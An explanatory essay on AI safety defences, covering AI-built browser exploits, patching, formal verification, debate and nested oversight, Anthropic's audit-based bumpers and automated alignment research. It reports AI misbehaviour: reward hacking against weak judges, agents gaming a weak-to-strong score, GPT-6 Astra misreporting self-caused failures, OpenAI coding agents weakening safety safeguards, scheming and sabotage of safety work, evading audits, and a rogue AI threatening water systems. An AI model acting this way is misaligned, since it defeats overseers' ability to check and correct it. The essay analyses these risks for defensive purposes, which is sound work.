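Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to produce a working attack on each of six consecutive Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each time. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). A similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser failed despite costing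 about $100,000. Mozilla has since repaired a flaw that all six attacks relied on.

Once a fix is public, defenders may have a day or two to install it, however far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. Mozilla can respond by shipping updates sooner after it publishes the code. Installing updates quickly is harder for a hospital, which may need to test them before installing them on machines that keep patients alive.

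### Equipment that nobody updates

Many organisations take far longer than two days to install patches. SANS reports that in December 2024 at least 48,933 SonicWall network security devices reachable from the internet were still unpatched against a flaw that ransomware gangs had been exploiting since September or earlier. Many of the owners had no dedicated security staff. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch that would have stopped it.

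Some equipment will never get a patch. Its manufacturer may have closed or stopped supporting it, or it may be unable to receive updates. Factories are also reluctant to stop a machine that runs day and night, and industrial controllers can stay in use for decades. If AI finds a flaw in such a device, defenders get only a warning, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it for as long as the device stays connected.

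The owner can replace the device, disconnect it, or put newer equipment in front of it that blocks unnecessary traffic. Anthropic recommends general precautions of this kind, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, because they don't depend on any one patch arriving in time. But these measures require money and skilled workers, which AI does little to provide.

Unpatched old equipment matters less for some takeover routes than for others. A 20-year-old pump controller can't run a large AI model, so a rogue AI couldn't use it to host a copy of itself. But the AI could still use the controller to shut off the water, or threaten to.

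### Proving that software has no flaws of a certain kind

Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of a specified kind, which finding flaws one at a time can never do. A programmer writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then someone proves that the code meets it for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof.

Suppose a program holds a list of n items, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and a stranger sends it a number i to choose one. Reading past the end of the list might reveal private data. The programmer therefore adds a function, safe(i), which returns 0 if i is negative, n − 1 if i is n or more, and i itself otherwise. The specification is:

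0 ≤ safe(i) ≤ n − 1 for every i

If i is a 64-bit number, it has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. A proof needs only three cases, one for each thing the function can return. It also exposes a mistake in how the function handles an empty list. In that case n is 0 and there is no valid item to return, so the checker will reject the proof until the programmer deals with it.

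Real programs are much harder to verify. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers verified in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years. Because verification takes so much work, almost nobody does it for ordinary software.

AI made long proofs much easier to produce in 2026. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* describes how agents did the same in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis first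 appeared as 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but a computer finished checking it the next day.

This is strong evidence that writing proofs no longer needs decades of expert labour, but weaker evidence that verified software will soon be common. Unlike the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line and never changes, a specification for a web browser would be enormous, and every new release would need new proofs. Programmers would also have to rewrite much existing code before anyone could prove anything useful about it.

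Verification also helps when people don't fully trust the AI. A misaligned model could hide a new flaw in a patch and a reviewer might miss it, but a sound checker would reject a false proof. People therefore need to trust only the checker and the specification.

### What a proof leaves out

The specification can be wrong. A version of safe(i) that always returned 0 would satisfy the specification above, although every user would get the first item on the list whatever they asked for. That error is easy to spot, but a specification with thousands of conditions could omit one that nobody thought of. An AI could draft the conditions, but people would still have to decide whether the draft matched what they wanted.

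Proofs about software also assume that the hardware behaves as its designers describe. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in common processors that could leak a program's secrets even if its code was correct. Engineers can verify chip designs too, but a factory can still make a faulty chip, and a processor already in use is difficult to repair. A proof that a program encrypts messages correctly also doesn't show that the encryption is hard to break.

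A proof about software does not cover the people who use it. One bank in Project Glasswing nearly sent $1.5 million to a criminal who had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Mythos Preview helped stop the payment, but banking software without any flaws would still have sent it, because the instruction seemed to come from the customer.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

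Defenders have good reason to expect an advantage in the long run. They can search their code for flaws before its release gives attackers the chance to do the same, and one repair can protect every user. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Anthropic expects software to become far safer eventually, but warns of a dangerous period before then, while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

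Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies in the same article that Delangue overstates the case. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, he points out, and a hospital can't. Attackers also need only one flaw, so defenders have to be very thorough. Suppose a program has N serious flaws, an attacker's model finds each with probability a, and users have installed a repair for each with probability d. If these are independent, the chance that the attacker finds nothing usable is:

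(1 − a(1 − d))^N

If software has 100 flaws and an attacker finds half of them, the chance that all the flaws they find have been repaired is 0.6% when users have installed 90% of the repairs, 61% at 99%, and 95% at 99.9%. Installing the first 90% of repairs therefore achieves almost nothing against an attacker who needs only one unrepaired flaw, but going from 90% to 99% helps a great deal.

The independence assumption may be too pessimistic. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so attackers will mostly find ones that defenders have already repaired. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is some sign of this overlap. However, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new flaws in Firefox months after Mozilla had fixed the 271 from its work with Mythos Preview. The smaller number might mean that Firefox is running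 out of flaws, but it might also be that each stronger model finds flaws that weaker ones missed, or that programmers had added new ones in the meantime.

Researchers could test this by running a series of models on one unchanged version of a program. If each new model finds fewer serious flaws than the last, defenders can expect to eventually find and fix them all. Anthropic's backlog and the share of devices that remain open to known attacks are also useful measures. For now, the evidence suggests that defenders are winning in a few well-funded products such as browsers, and that attackers have the advantage wherever patches arrive slowly or not at all.

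### What AI repair needs, withstands and fails against

Finding and repairing flaws at this scale needs AI below takeover level and people to check and install the repairs. It can protect against an attacker whose AI is no better at finding flaws than the defenders' AI, as long as the repairs are installed first. It can't be expected to keep out a superintelligence, except where a proof rules out a whole kind of flaw and both the specification and the hardware are sound. It fails if repairs arrive too late, if equipment can't be updated, if the attacking AI is the first to reach its level of capability, or if the attacker deceives people instead of breaking into their software.

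## Using weaker AI to check stronger AI

A simple program can check a mathematical proof written by an AI far more capable than any person, but no such checker exists for most of what people want from AI. If an AI drafts a treaty or designs a power station, whoever judges the result may understand it less well than the AI does. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how people, or a weaker AI they trust, can supervise a more capable AI.

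Much of this oversight happens during training. Developers reward a model for answers that a judge approves, so when the judge misses a certain kind of mistake, the model learns to make it. Developers may also rely on the same judge to decide whether the finished model is safe to use.

### Debate as help for the judge

Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) depends on "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge its own work. The aim is for a person to judge each answer as well as they would if they understood all the AI's reasons for it and could reflect on it without limit.

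Suppose an AI writes a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a long time to check it, but if a second AI points out a flaw in a few lines, a lawyer can quickly tell whether the flaw is real. The second AI might be mistaken or dishonest too, so the first one gets to reply. This method is called debate, and Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models. Both debaters are copies of one model, and training rewards whichever copy convinces the judge, who in this example is the lawyer.

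In theory, debate lets a judge settle arguments much too long to read. Suppose every claim in an argument depends on two smaller claims, each of those depends on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level has 2^20 claims, or about a million. At each level, one debater picks the smaller claim it thinks is false and the other defends it. After 20 steps they reach a single basic claim, which the judge can check. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which almost certainly includes many problems the judge could not solve alone.

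Debate works only if the critic can find the mistake in its opponent's argument. A long argument may contain one false claim among a million, and neither debater may know which it is. An honest critic who has to guess then has a one-in-a-million chance of leading the judge to it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. For debate to work, it must therefore be easier to refute a lie than to construct one that nobody can refute, and DeepMind treats whether this is true as an open question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a newer form of debate that its authors believe avoids the problem.

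Amplified oversight corrects bad feedback, but even with a perfect judge, a model could give good answers throughout training and still pursue some other goal in an unfamiliar situation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that existing theory explains which answers a judge can certify but ignores whether the model learns to give them. The safety case sketch is mainly about low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster and developers can correct errors as they appear, whereas in an attempted takeover one missed error may be enough to cause disaster.

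### How well debate works in experiments

The best evidence that debate improves training comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept. With a critic, the judge remained about as accurate as before. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic therefore closed this share of the gap:

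(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

The gain of two percentage points is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because on tasks without known answers a developer can't see when a model has started to get worse. But the result depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic soon won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably go wrong in this way unless developers restrict the players.

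In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answers to programming or logic problems were right. Adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

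In one of the successful pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzle answers from Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 could solve only 29% of these puzzles itself, while Opus 4.6 could solve 61%, so a model can usefully judge work that it usually couldn't do. However, Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Code and puzzles are also unusually easy to check.

People may gain more from debate than weak AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known area of science or technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single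 AI argue for one answer did not help. The best method of combining several people's votes reached 65.3%.

Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Both models had less room to improve than the human judges, so the comparison between people and AI is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The human result is also modest, since random guessing would give 50%.

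Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. A manipulative style of argument moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. This is about half the gain that Carro and colleagues found from debate, although the tasks were different. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. But training that rewarded debaters for winning over human judges would select for persuasive arguments in much the same way.

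### Measuring oversight as a game

These experiments test particular pairs of models, but developers also need to know how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which a model tries to defeat its overseer.

Engels and colleagues scored the players with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten times for every loss. Each AI model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The researchers used the game results to give each model two more ratings, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. They then fitted lines to these ratings to estimate how much general ability helps in each role.

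| Game | The overseer's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for harmful behaviour hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
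| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a fictional story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The estimates suggest that a debate judge does barely better than chance at this gap. Debate appears much safer than the other games because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while an overseer playing the other games at random would almost never win.

The percentages are also extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377 and no two were 400 points apart. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which is far behind today's models. The researchers had told the models to play their roles, so the models were writing a story about an escape rather than attempting one. The figures are therefore poor predictions of how often real oversight would fail.

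Whether greater general ability favoured the overseer depended on the game. In Debate, more capable models judged more accurately but were no harder to judge as debaters. In Backdoor Code, stronger models improved faster at planting the harmful behaviour than at finding it. This was because more of their programs worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect. Developers should therefore prefer forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more than the model it oversees from each improvement in general ability.

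### Chains of overseers

If the capability gap is too wide for one overseer, developers could divide it among several. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and the success rates above already assume the best number of steps. DeepMind proposes a similar method called bootstrapping, in which the previous, already aligned generation of AI judges the new one.

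A simplified version of the formula in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* shows when a chain helps. Let one check succeed with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((gap − A)/400))

The gap is the difference in general ability between the overseer and the model it checks, and A is the overseer's built-in advantage, both in Elo points. If A is 400, the overseer succeeds ten times out of eleven against an equally capable model and half the time against a model 400 points stronger.

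Suppose A is 400 and the total gap is 800. A single check across the whole gap succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. If four checks each cover a gap of 200, each succeeds 76% of the time. All four have to succeed, because one failure could make a misaligned model the next overseer, so the chain succeeds with probability 0.76^4, or 33%. With eight checks across gaps of 100, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all eight succeed only 27% of the time.

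| Number of checks | Gap at each check | Chain succeeds if A = 0 | Chain succeeds if A = 400 | Chain succeeds if A = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

Splitting the gap makes each check easier but adds more chances to fail. However small the gap, a check is no more likely to succeed than it would be against an equally capable model. That limit is 91% if A is 400, so a few extra checks add little risk compared with the benefit of smaller gaps. If A is 0, the limit is 50%, and each extra check at least halves the chance that the whole chain succeeds, which is more than the smaller gaps can make up for. Engels and colleagues proved that a single check is always best when A is 0.

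The overseer's advantage therefore matters more than the length of the chain. A formal proof gives the checker such a large advantage that a chain is unnecessary. An overseer judging a long-term economic plan might have no advantage, or even a disadvantage, because the plan's author could know about problems that will not appear for years.

The best chain in the table still fails 12% of the time. By comparison, American nuclear regulators aim for fewer than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

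Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the checks are independent. If they tended to succeed or fail together, the chain of four could succeed more than 33% of the time, up to the 76% of a single check. It would succeed less often if a small flaw that got past one overseer made the next less reliable. Engels and colleagues measured only single checks, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger in a real chain.

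Developers would also have to repeat the process as they built new models. If each round fails with probability f and rounds are a time τ apart, the time until control is as likely lost as kept is:

t = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − f)

If there is a round every six months and each has a 10% chance of failure, t is about 3.3 years. With a 1% chance, t is about 34 years. The formula assumes people can never recover from a failure, which is too pessimistic if they can notice and correct a misaligned model.

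### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* describes a way to catch and correct such failures. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. A developer first trains a model to be as well aligned as possible, then audits it in several ways, such as studying its internal workings and testing its behaviour in unusual situations. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training, changes whatever seems responsible and tries again. The developer continues to monitor the model after release and may retrain it if new warning signs appear.

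Developers already do some of this. When partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on programming tasks, Anthropic adjusted the training, which partly fixed the problem. OpenAI similarly abandoned a training run in September 2026.

DeepMind's amplified oversight allows the model under examination to be superhuman, but needs it to reveal flaws in a form that people can judge. Bootstrapping also requires the previous model to be aligned. Anthropic's bumpers strategy allows the new model to be misaligned at first, but assumes that it is roughly as capable as a human expert, that at least one audit would expose any dangerous misalignment in time, and that existing training methods can eventually produce an aligned model.

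In 2025 the company argued that there had been essentially no cases of naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing would clearly have missed. Its staff have since taken about seven months to find the break-in by Claude Opus 4.6, which shows that detection can still be slow. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AI models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected.

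Passing the audits is also weaker evidence after many failed attempts. Let q be the share of training attempts that produce an aligned model, and m the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass, the chance that a model which passes is aligned is:

q / (q + (1 − q)m)

Suppose m is 2%. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the developer will need about two attempts on average, and a model that passes is 98% likely to be aligned. If only 2% of attempts produce an aligned model, the developer will need about 25, and a model that passes is only 51% likely to be aligned. The audits are equally good in both cases. But a developer who needs 25 attempts has learned that its training rarely works, so a pass is more likely to be a mistake.

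The audits may also become less effective with use, because a developer who keeps changing the training until a model passes may be selecting for models that evade the tests. Anthropic thinks a large and varied set of audits might still work after thousands of rounds, while a set of two or three could fail after a handful. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the audits varied and to treat repeated failure as a sign that the method needs to change.

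Anthropic expects the strategy to stop working once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning. Existing training methods might no longer align such a model, and it might evade the audits in ways no human tester had imagined. The company hopes that by then AI at about the level of human experts will be doing much of the research needed to find a better one.

### What checking by weaker AI needs, withstands and fails against

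The first judge can be a person or an AI below takeover level, though debate also needs a stronger AI to argue or criticise. If a chain of overseers continues past the takeover threshold, the later overseers must be intent-aligned, takeover-level AIs. Current evidence supports using judges to check models moderately more capable than they are, mainly on tasks where mistakes are easy to check. No good evidence shows that any of these methods could reliably oversee a superintelligence. Oversight fails if the stronger model can mislead the judge, if one overseer in a chain approves a misaligned successor, or if a model's misalignment stays hidden until it is too late to retrain it.

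## Using AI to do alignment research

Nobody knows how to oversee an AI far more capable than its judges, and the leading AI companies hope that AI will help them find out. An AI too weak to take over would do alignment research, and the results would let people trust an AI strong enough to take over. This plan connects the defences that use below-takeover AI to those that need takeover-level AI. If it fails, developers may reach the takeover threshold relying only on human research to judge whether the next model is safe.

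AI already does some of the routine work in alignment research. It grades other models' answers during training, labels parts of a model's internal workings, and reads transcripts for signs that a model is faking good behaviour. Under the full plan, AI would also propose ideas, criticise them, choose experiments and interpret the results.

### The race between two feedback loops

Carlsmith's argument for using AI to do alignment research rests on two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up AI development, which produces still more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them align, evaluate and restrain AI better, which lets them safely use more capable AI. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or hold it back. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith worries most about a race in which AI speeds up capabilities work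 while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human labor.

A simple model shows what keeping pace requires. Suppose people working alone would need 12 months to build the next model and 12 months to learn how to make it safe. AI works s times as fast as people, but people still have to do a share h of each job. Each job then takes this many months:

12 × (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose people must do 5% of the capability work but 30% of the safety work, because safety results are harder to check.

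| AI's speed compared with people (s) | Months to build the next model | Months to make it safe | Months of slowdown needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever people have to do a larger share of the safety work than of the capability work. The mismatch grows as AI gets faster, and at 100 times human speed, the safety work takes about five times as long as building the model. A company could assign more of its AI to safety, but that speeds up only the part that AI can do. Whether safety work keeps up therefore depends mostly on how long it has to wait for people, and much of that wait is for someone to check the results.

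### Aiming for an AI alignment researcher

Carlsmith's target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It means AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

Building an AI that can do alignment research should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could get there faster by building the AI researcher first. The AI researcher might also succeed where people alone would fail. People could still oversee its research and step in only when they found a problem.

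Carlsmith expects that an AI able to escape human control would also be able to do alignment research at this level, since a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. If so, somebody would probably have an AI capable of this research for a while before anyone lost control. This is plausible for an AI with broad abilities, but one that was much better at hacking than at research could become dangerous before it could do the research.

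### Carlsmith's three objections and his replies

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith gives three main reasons the plan might fail. People may be unable to judge the AI's work. The AI may sabotage safety research while doing other work well. Or it may gain dangerous options, such as a chance to copy itself out of the company.

Carlsmith replies that people can judge AI research by examining either the work or the AI that produced it. AI critics can help people examine the work, as in debate. To examine the AI, researchers can test it on problems they know how to grade and study how its behaviour carries over to problems they don't. Carlsmith thinks such tests could be very informative, even without a view of the AI's internal workings, as long as it isn't trying to mislead anyone. He is less sure how much AI help can improve human judgement, and doubts that it would let average online gig workers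 evaluate new research in string theory.

Many industries want to automate work that is hard to judge, so Carlsmith expects a lot of money to go into making that possible. The difficulty of judging work should also slow down capability research. He takes only limited comfort from this, because mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and AI might transform the other sciences too late to help with alignment.

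Sabotage is harder to deal with. Carlsmith calls an AI "scheming" if it secretly works against people to gain power, and he sees three ways around the problem. The AIs that do the research might not scheme, developers might detect or prevent scheming, or they might get good research even from AIs that scheme. He calls the third option "quite scary" because people would have to judge every result on its merits. Even perfect judges wouldn't solve the whole problem, since an AI could withhold its best ideas.

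On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). A company therefore can't give agents access to its safety code and assume that the code will stay sound. The incident doesn't prove that the agents were scheming, since an agent can also weaken a safeguard by mistake or to finish a task sooner.

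Some dangerous options come with the work, because a useful research agent needs computing power, access to code and often permission to train other models. Carlsmith proposes using option control and starting while AI is still in the sweet spot. Agents could help test the controls, but their research has to make motivation control reliable before option control stops working.

Even if AI could do alignment research safely, developers might not get enough of it. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. Companies might also devote too little computing power or time to it. Carlsmith considers these practical problems extremely serious and says he doesn't have "fancy responses" to them.

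### The view that people must make the breakthrough first

Connor Leahy and colleagues argued in *The Compendium* (2024) that using AI to do alignment research involves an "ordering error", because people need to solve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. In their view, people who propose such plans assume that somebody will solve alignment along the way but never explain how, except to say that unaligned AIs will help.

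In early 2024, MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, believed that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment at all. They wanted researchers to make people smarter first, for example by running a copy of a human brain on a computer, and then leave alignment to them. That would probably take a long time, so the plan complements MIRI's proposal for a treaty that halts AI development.

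Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancing people and accepts that it may be the only way. But he doubts that the world can sustain a long enough pause, and thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before seriously trying to use it. Even if AI couldn't solve alignment, its research could produce evidence of how hard the problem is, which might persuade governments to stop.

Leahy's objection is too strong as a claim about all alignment research, because people can use a proof or software from an AI they don't trust if they can check it. The objection is much more convincing for work that people can judge only by thinking about it, because they must then rely mostly on the AI's honesty and good sense.

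### What AI could do in research by November 2026

The best figures on how well AI does research come from the companies that use it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished researchers' tasks without human help.

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
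| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Watching training runs for problems | | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | | 25% (August to October) |

Researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, in which the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the most advanced agents for three months. Staff also complained about the agents' poor research judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

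How much time an agent saves depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and a check takes c hours and always catches a failure. If the person redoes every failed task, the agent saves time on average only if:

c < p × T

For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, the check must take less than about 83 minutes. At March's success rate, the limit was 41 minutes. Checking whether a program runs faster takes much less time, but checking a new theory of how AI forms goals might take longer than three hours, and the reviewer could still be wrong.

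Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the October version of the test, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models met 65% of the standards that an employee's work would have to meet. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing such short outputs that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own setup had caused them.

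In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models for the November update and found that none met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Language models also tend to favour their own output. This is a particular problem for alignment research, because the plan relies on AI to review more papers than people could read, and a reviewer with this bias would approve the mistakes it was most likely to make itself.

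Epoch's tests cover the work of one small organisation, and the models are improving quickly. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Developers may therefore struggle to tell when an AI doing research has become dangerous or good enough to rely on.

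### Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave an AI agent a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. Working alone, the agent found the flaw in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers graded the results against the flaw they had planted, which nobody can do when a flaw arises naturally.

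A more ambitious experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), asked agents to invent methods for weak-to-strong supervision. In this setup a weak model's imperfect answers train a stronger model, much as people might have to train an AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the gap in performance that the training closed:

(trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

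As a baseline, two human researchers spent seven days improving methods from earlier work and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing results on a forum, and closed 97% within five more days. Their combined work took about 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The agents worked several times as many hours as the people, but few companies could hire human researchers at that price.

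The gains transferred only partly. The agents' best method closed 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems but only 47% on programming problems. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents may have exploited peculiarities of the small models and data they worked with.

Some agents also gamed the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to use it, so the weak model provided no supervision. Anthropic's researchers noticed and discounted the result, which they could do because the task had a clear purpose and the trick was simple. In a less familiar field, the purpose may be less clear and an AI's mistakes more complex, so researchers may miss them.

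METR's tests of how much AI speeds up research concern capabilities, not alignment. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster and were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Progress on this task can be measured by timing the program, so it is the sort of capabilities work we should expect AI to speed up first.

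### Work with a score and work without one

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can tell whether it is any good. The examples from alignment in this table are additions.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They check whether a score improved | Closing more of the weak-to-strong gap |
| Normal science | They repeat experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics | Finding out whether retraining removes a model's hidden goal |
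| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether tests on today's models say anything about a superintelligence |

People have a good record of judging normal science but a much worse one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the large part of alignment research that resembles normal science. He therefore proposes to automate the experimental work first, then use its results to improve the methods for judging everything else. Thousands of AI experimenters could measure when debate misleads a judge, how honesty on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and which tests catch a scheming model.

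This order is sensible, but even good experiments have to be relevant to the model people want to trust. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, examines a version of the plan in which agents write increasingly sophisticated safety cases for each new generation of AI. People hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment even if no agent is scheming, because alignment research includes many "fuzzy tasks" that are hard to supervise.

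Suppose a safety case depends on 20 findings, each with a 97% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is:

0.97^20 ≈ 54%

Each finding looks reliable, but if a single mistake would invalidate the safety case, the case as a whole is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A good safety case would include some redundancy so that it still holds despite a few mistakes. Redundancy helps less if all the findings came from copies of one model that share a blind spot.

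AI-written research can be a burden to check even in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October 2026, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The burden is milder in mathematics than in alignment research because mathematicians agree on what an error is and a computer can check a formal proof, while there is no agreement on what would count as an error in an argument that a superintelligence will stay loyal.

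A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that capability research may have a permanent advantage over alignment research because its progress is easier to measure. Developers can judge whether AI has become more capable by its revenue, and later by the world's production of chips and electricity, but have only fallible human judgement to tell them whether it is aligned. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but might not survive a failed attempt to align it.

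Using AI for alignment research depends on both measurable and conceptual work, but the final decision to trust a model that could take over depends on conceptual work. Experiments on AI that can't take over can show only that a method works on AI of that kind. Somebody then has to judge whether the method will still work when a model has options that no earlier model had. No safe experiment can fully settle this, because the realistic test would be to give the model a real chance to take over. Progress in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been in work whose results can be scored, so it supports the early stages of the plan much better than this final judgment.

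### When to spend a limited slowdown

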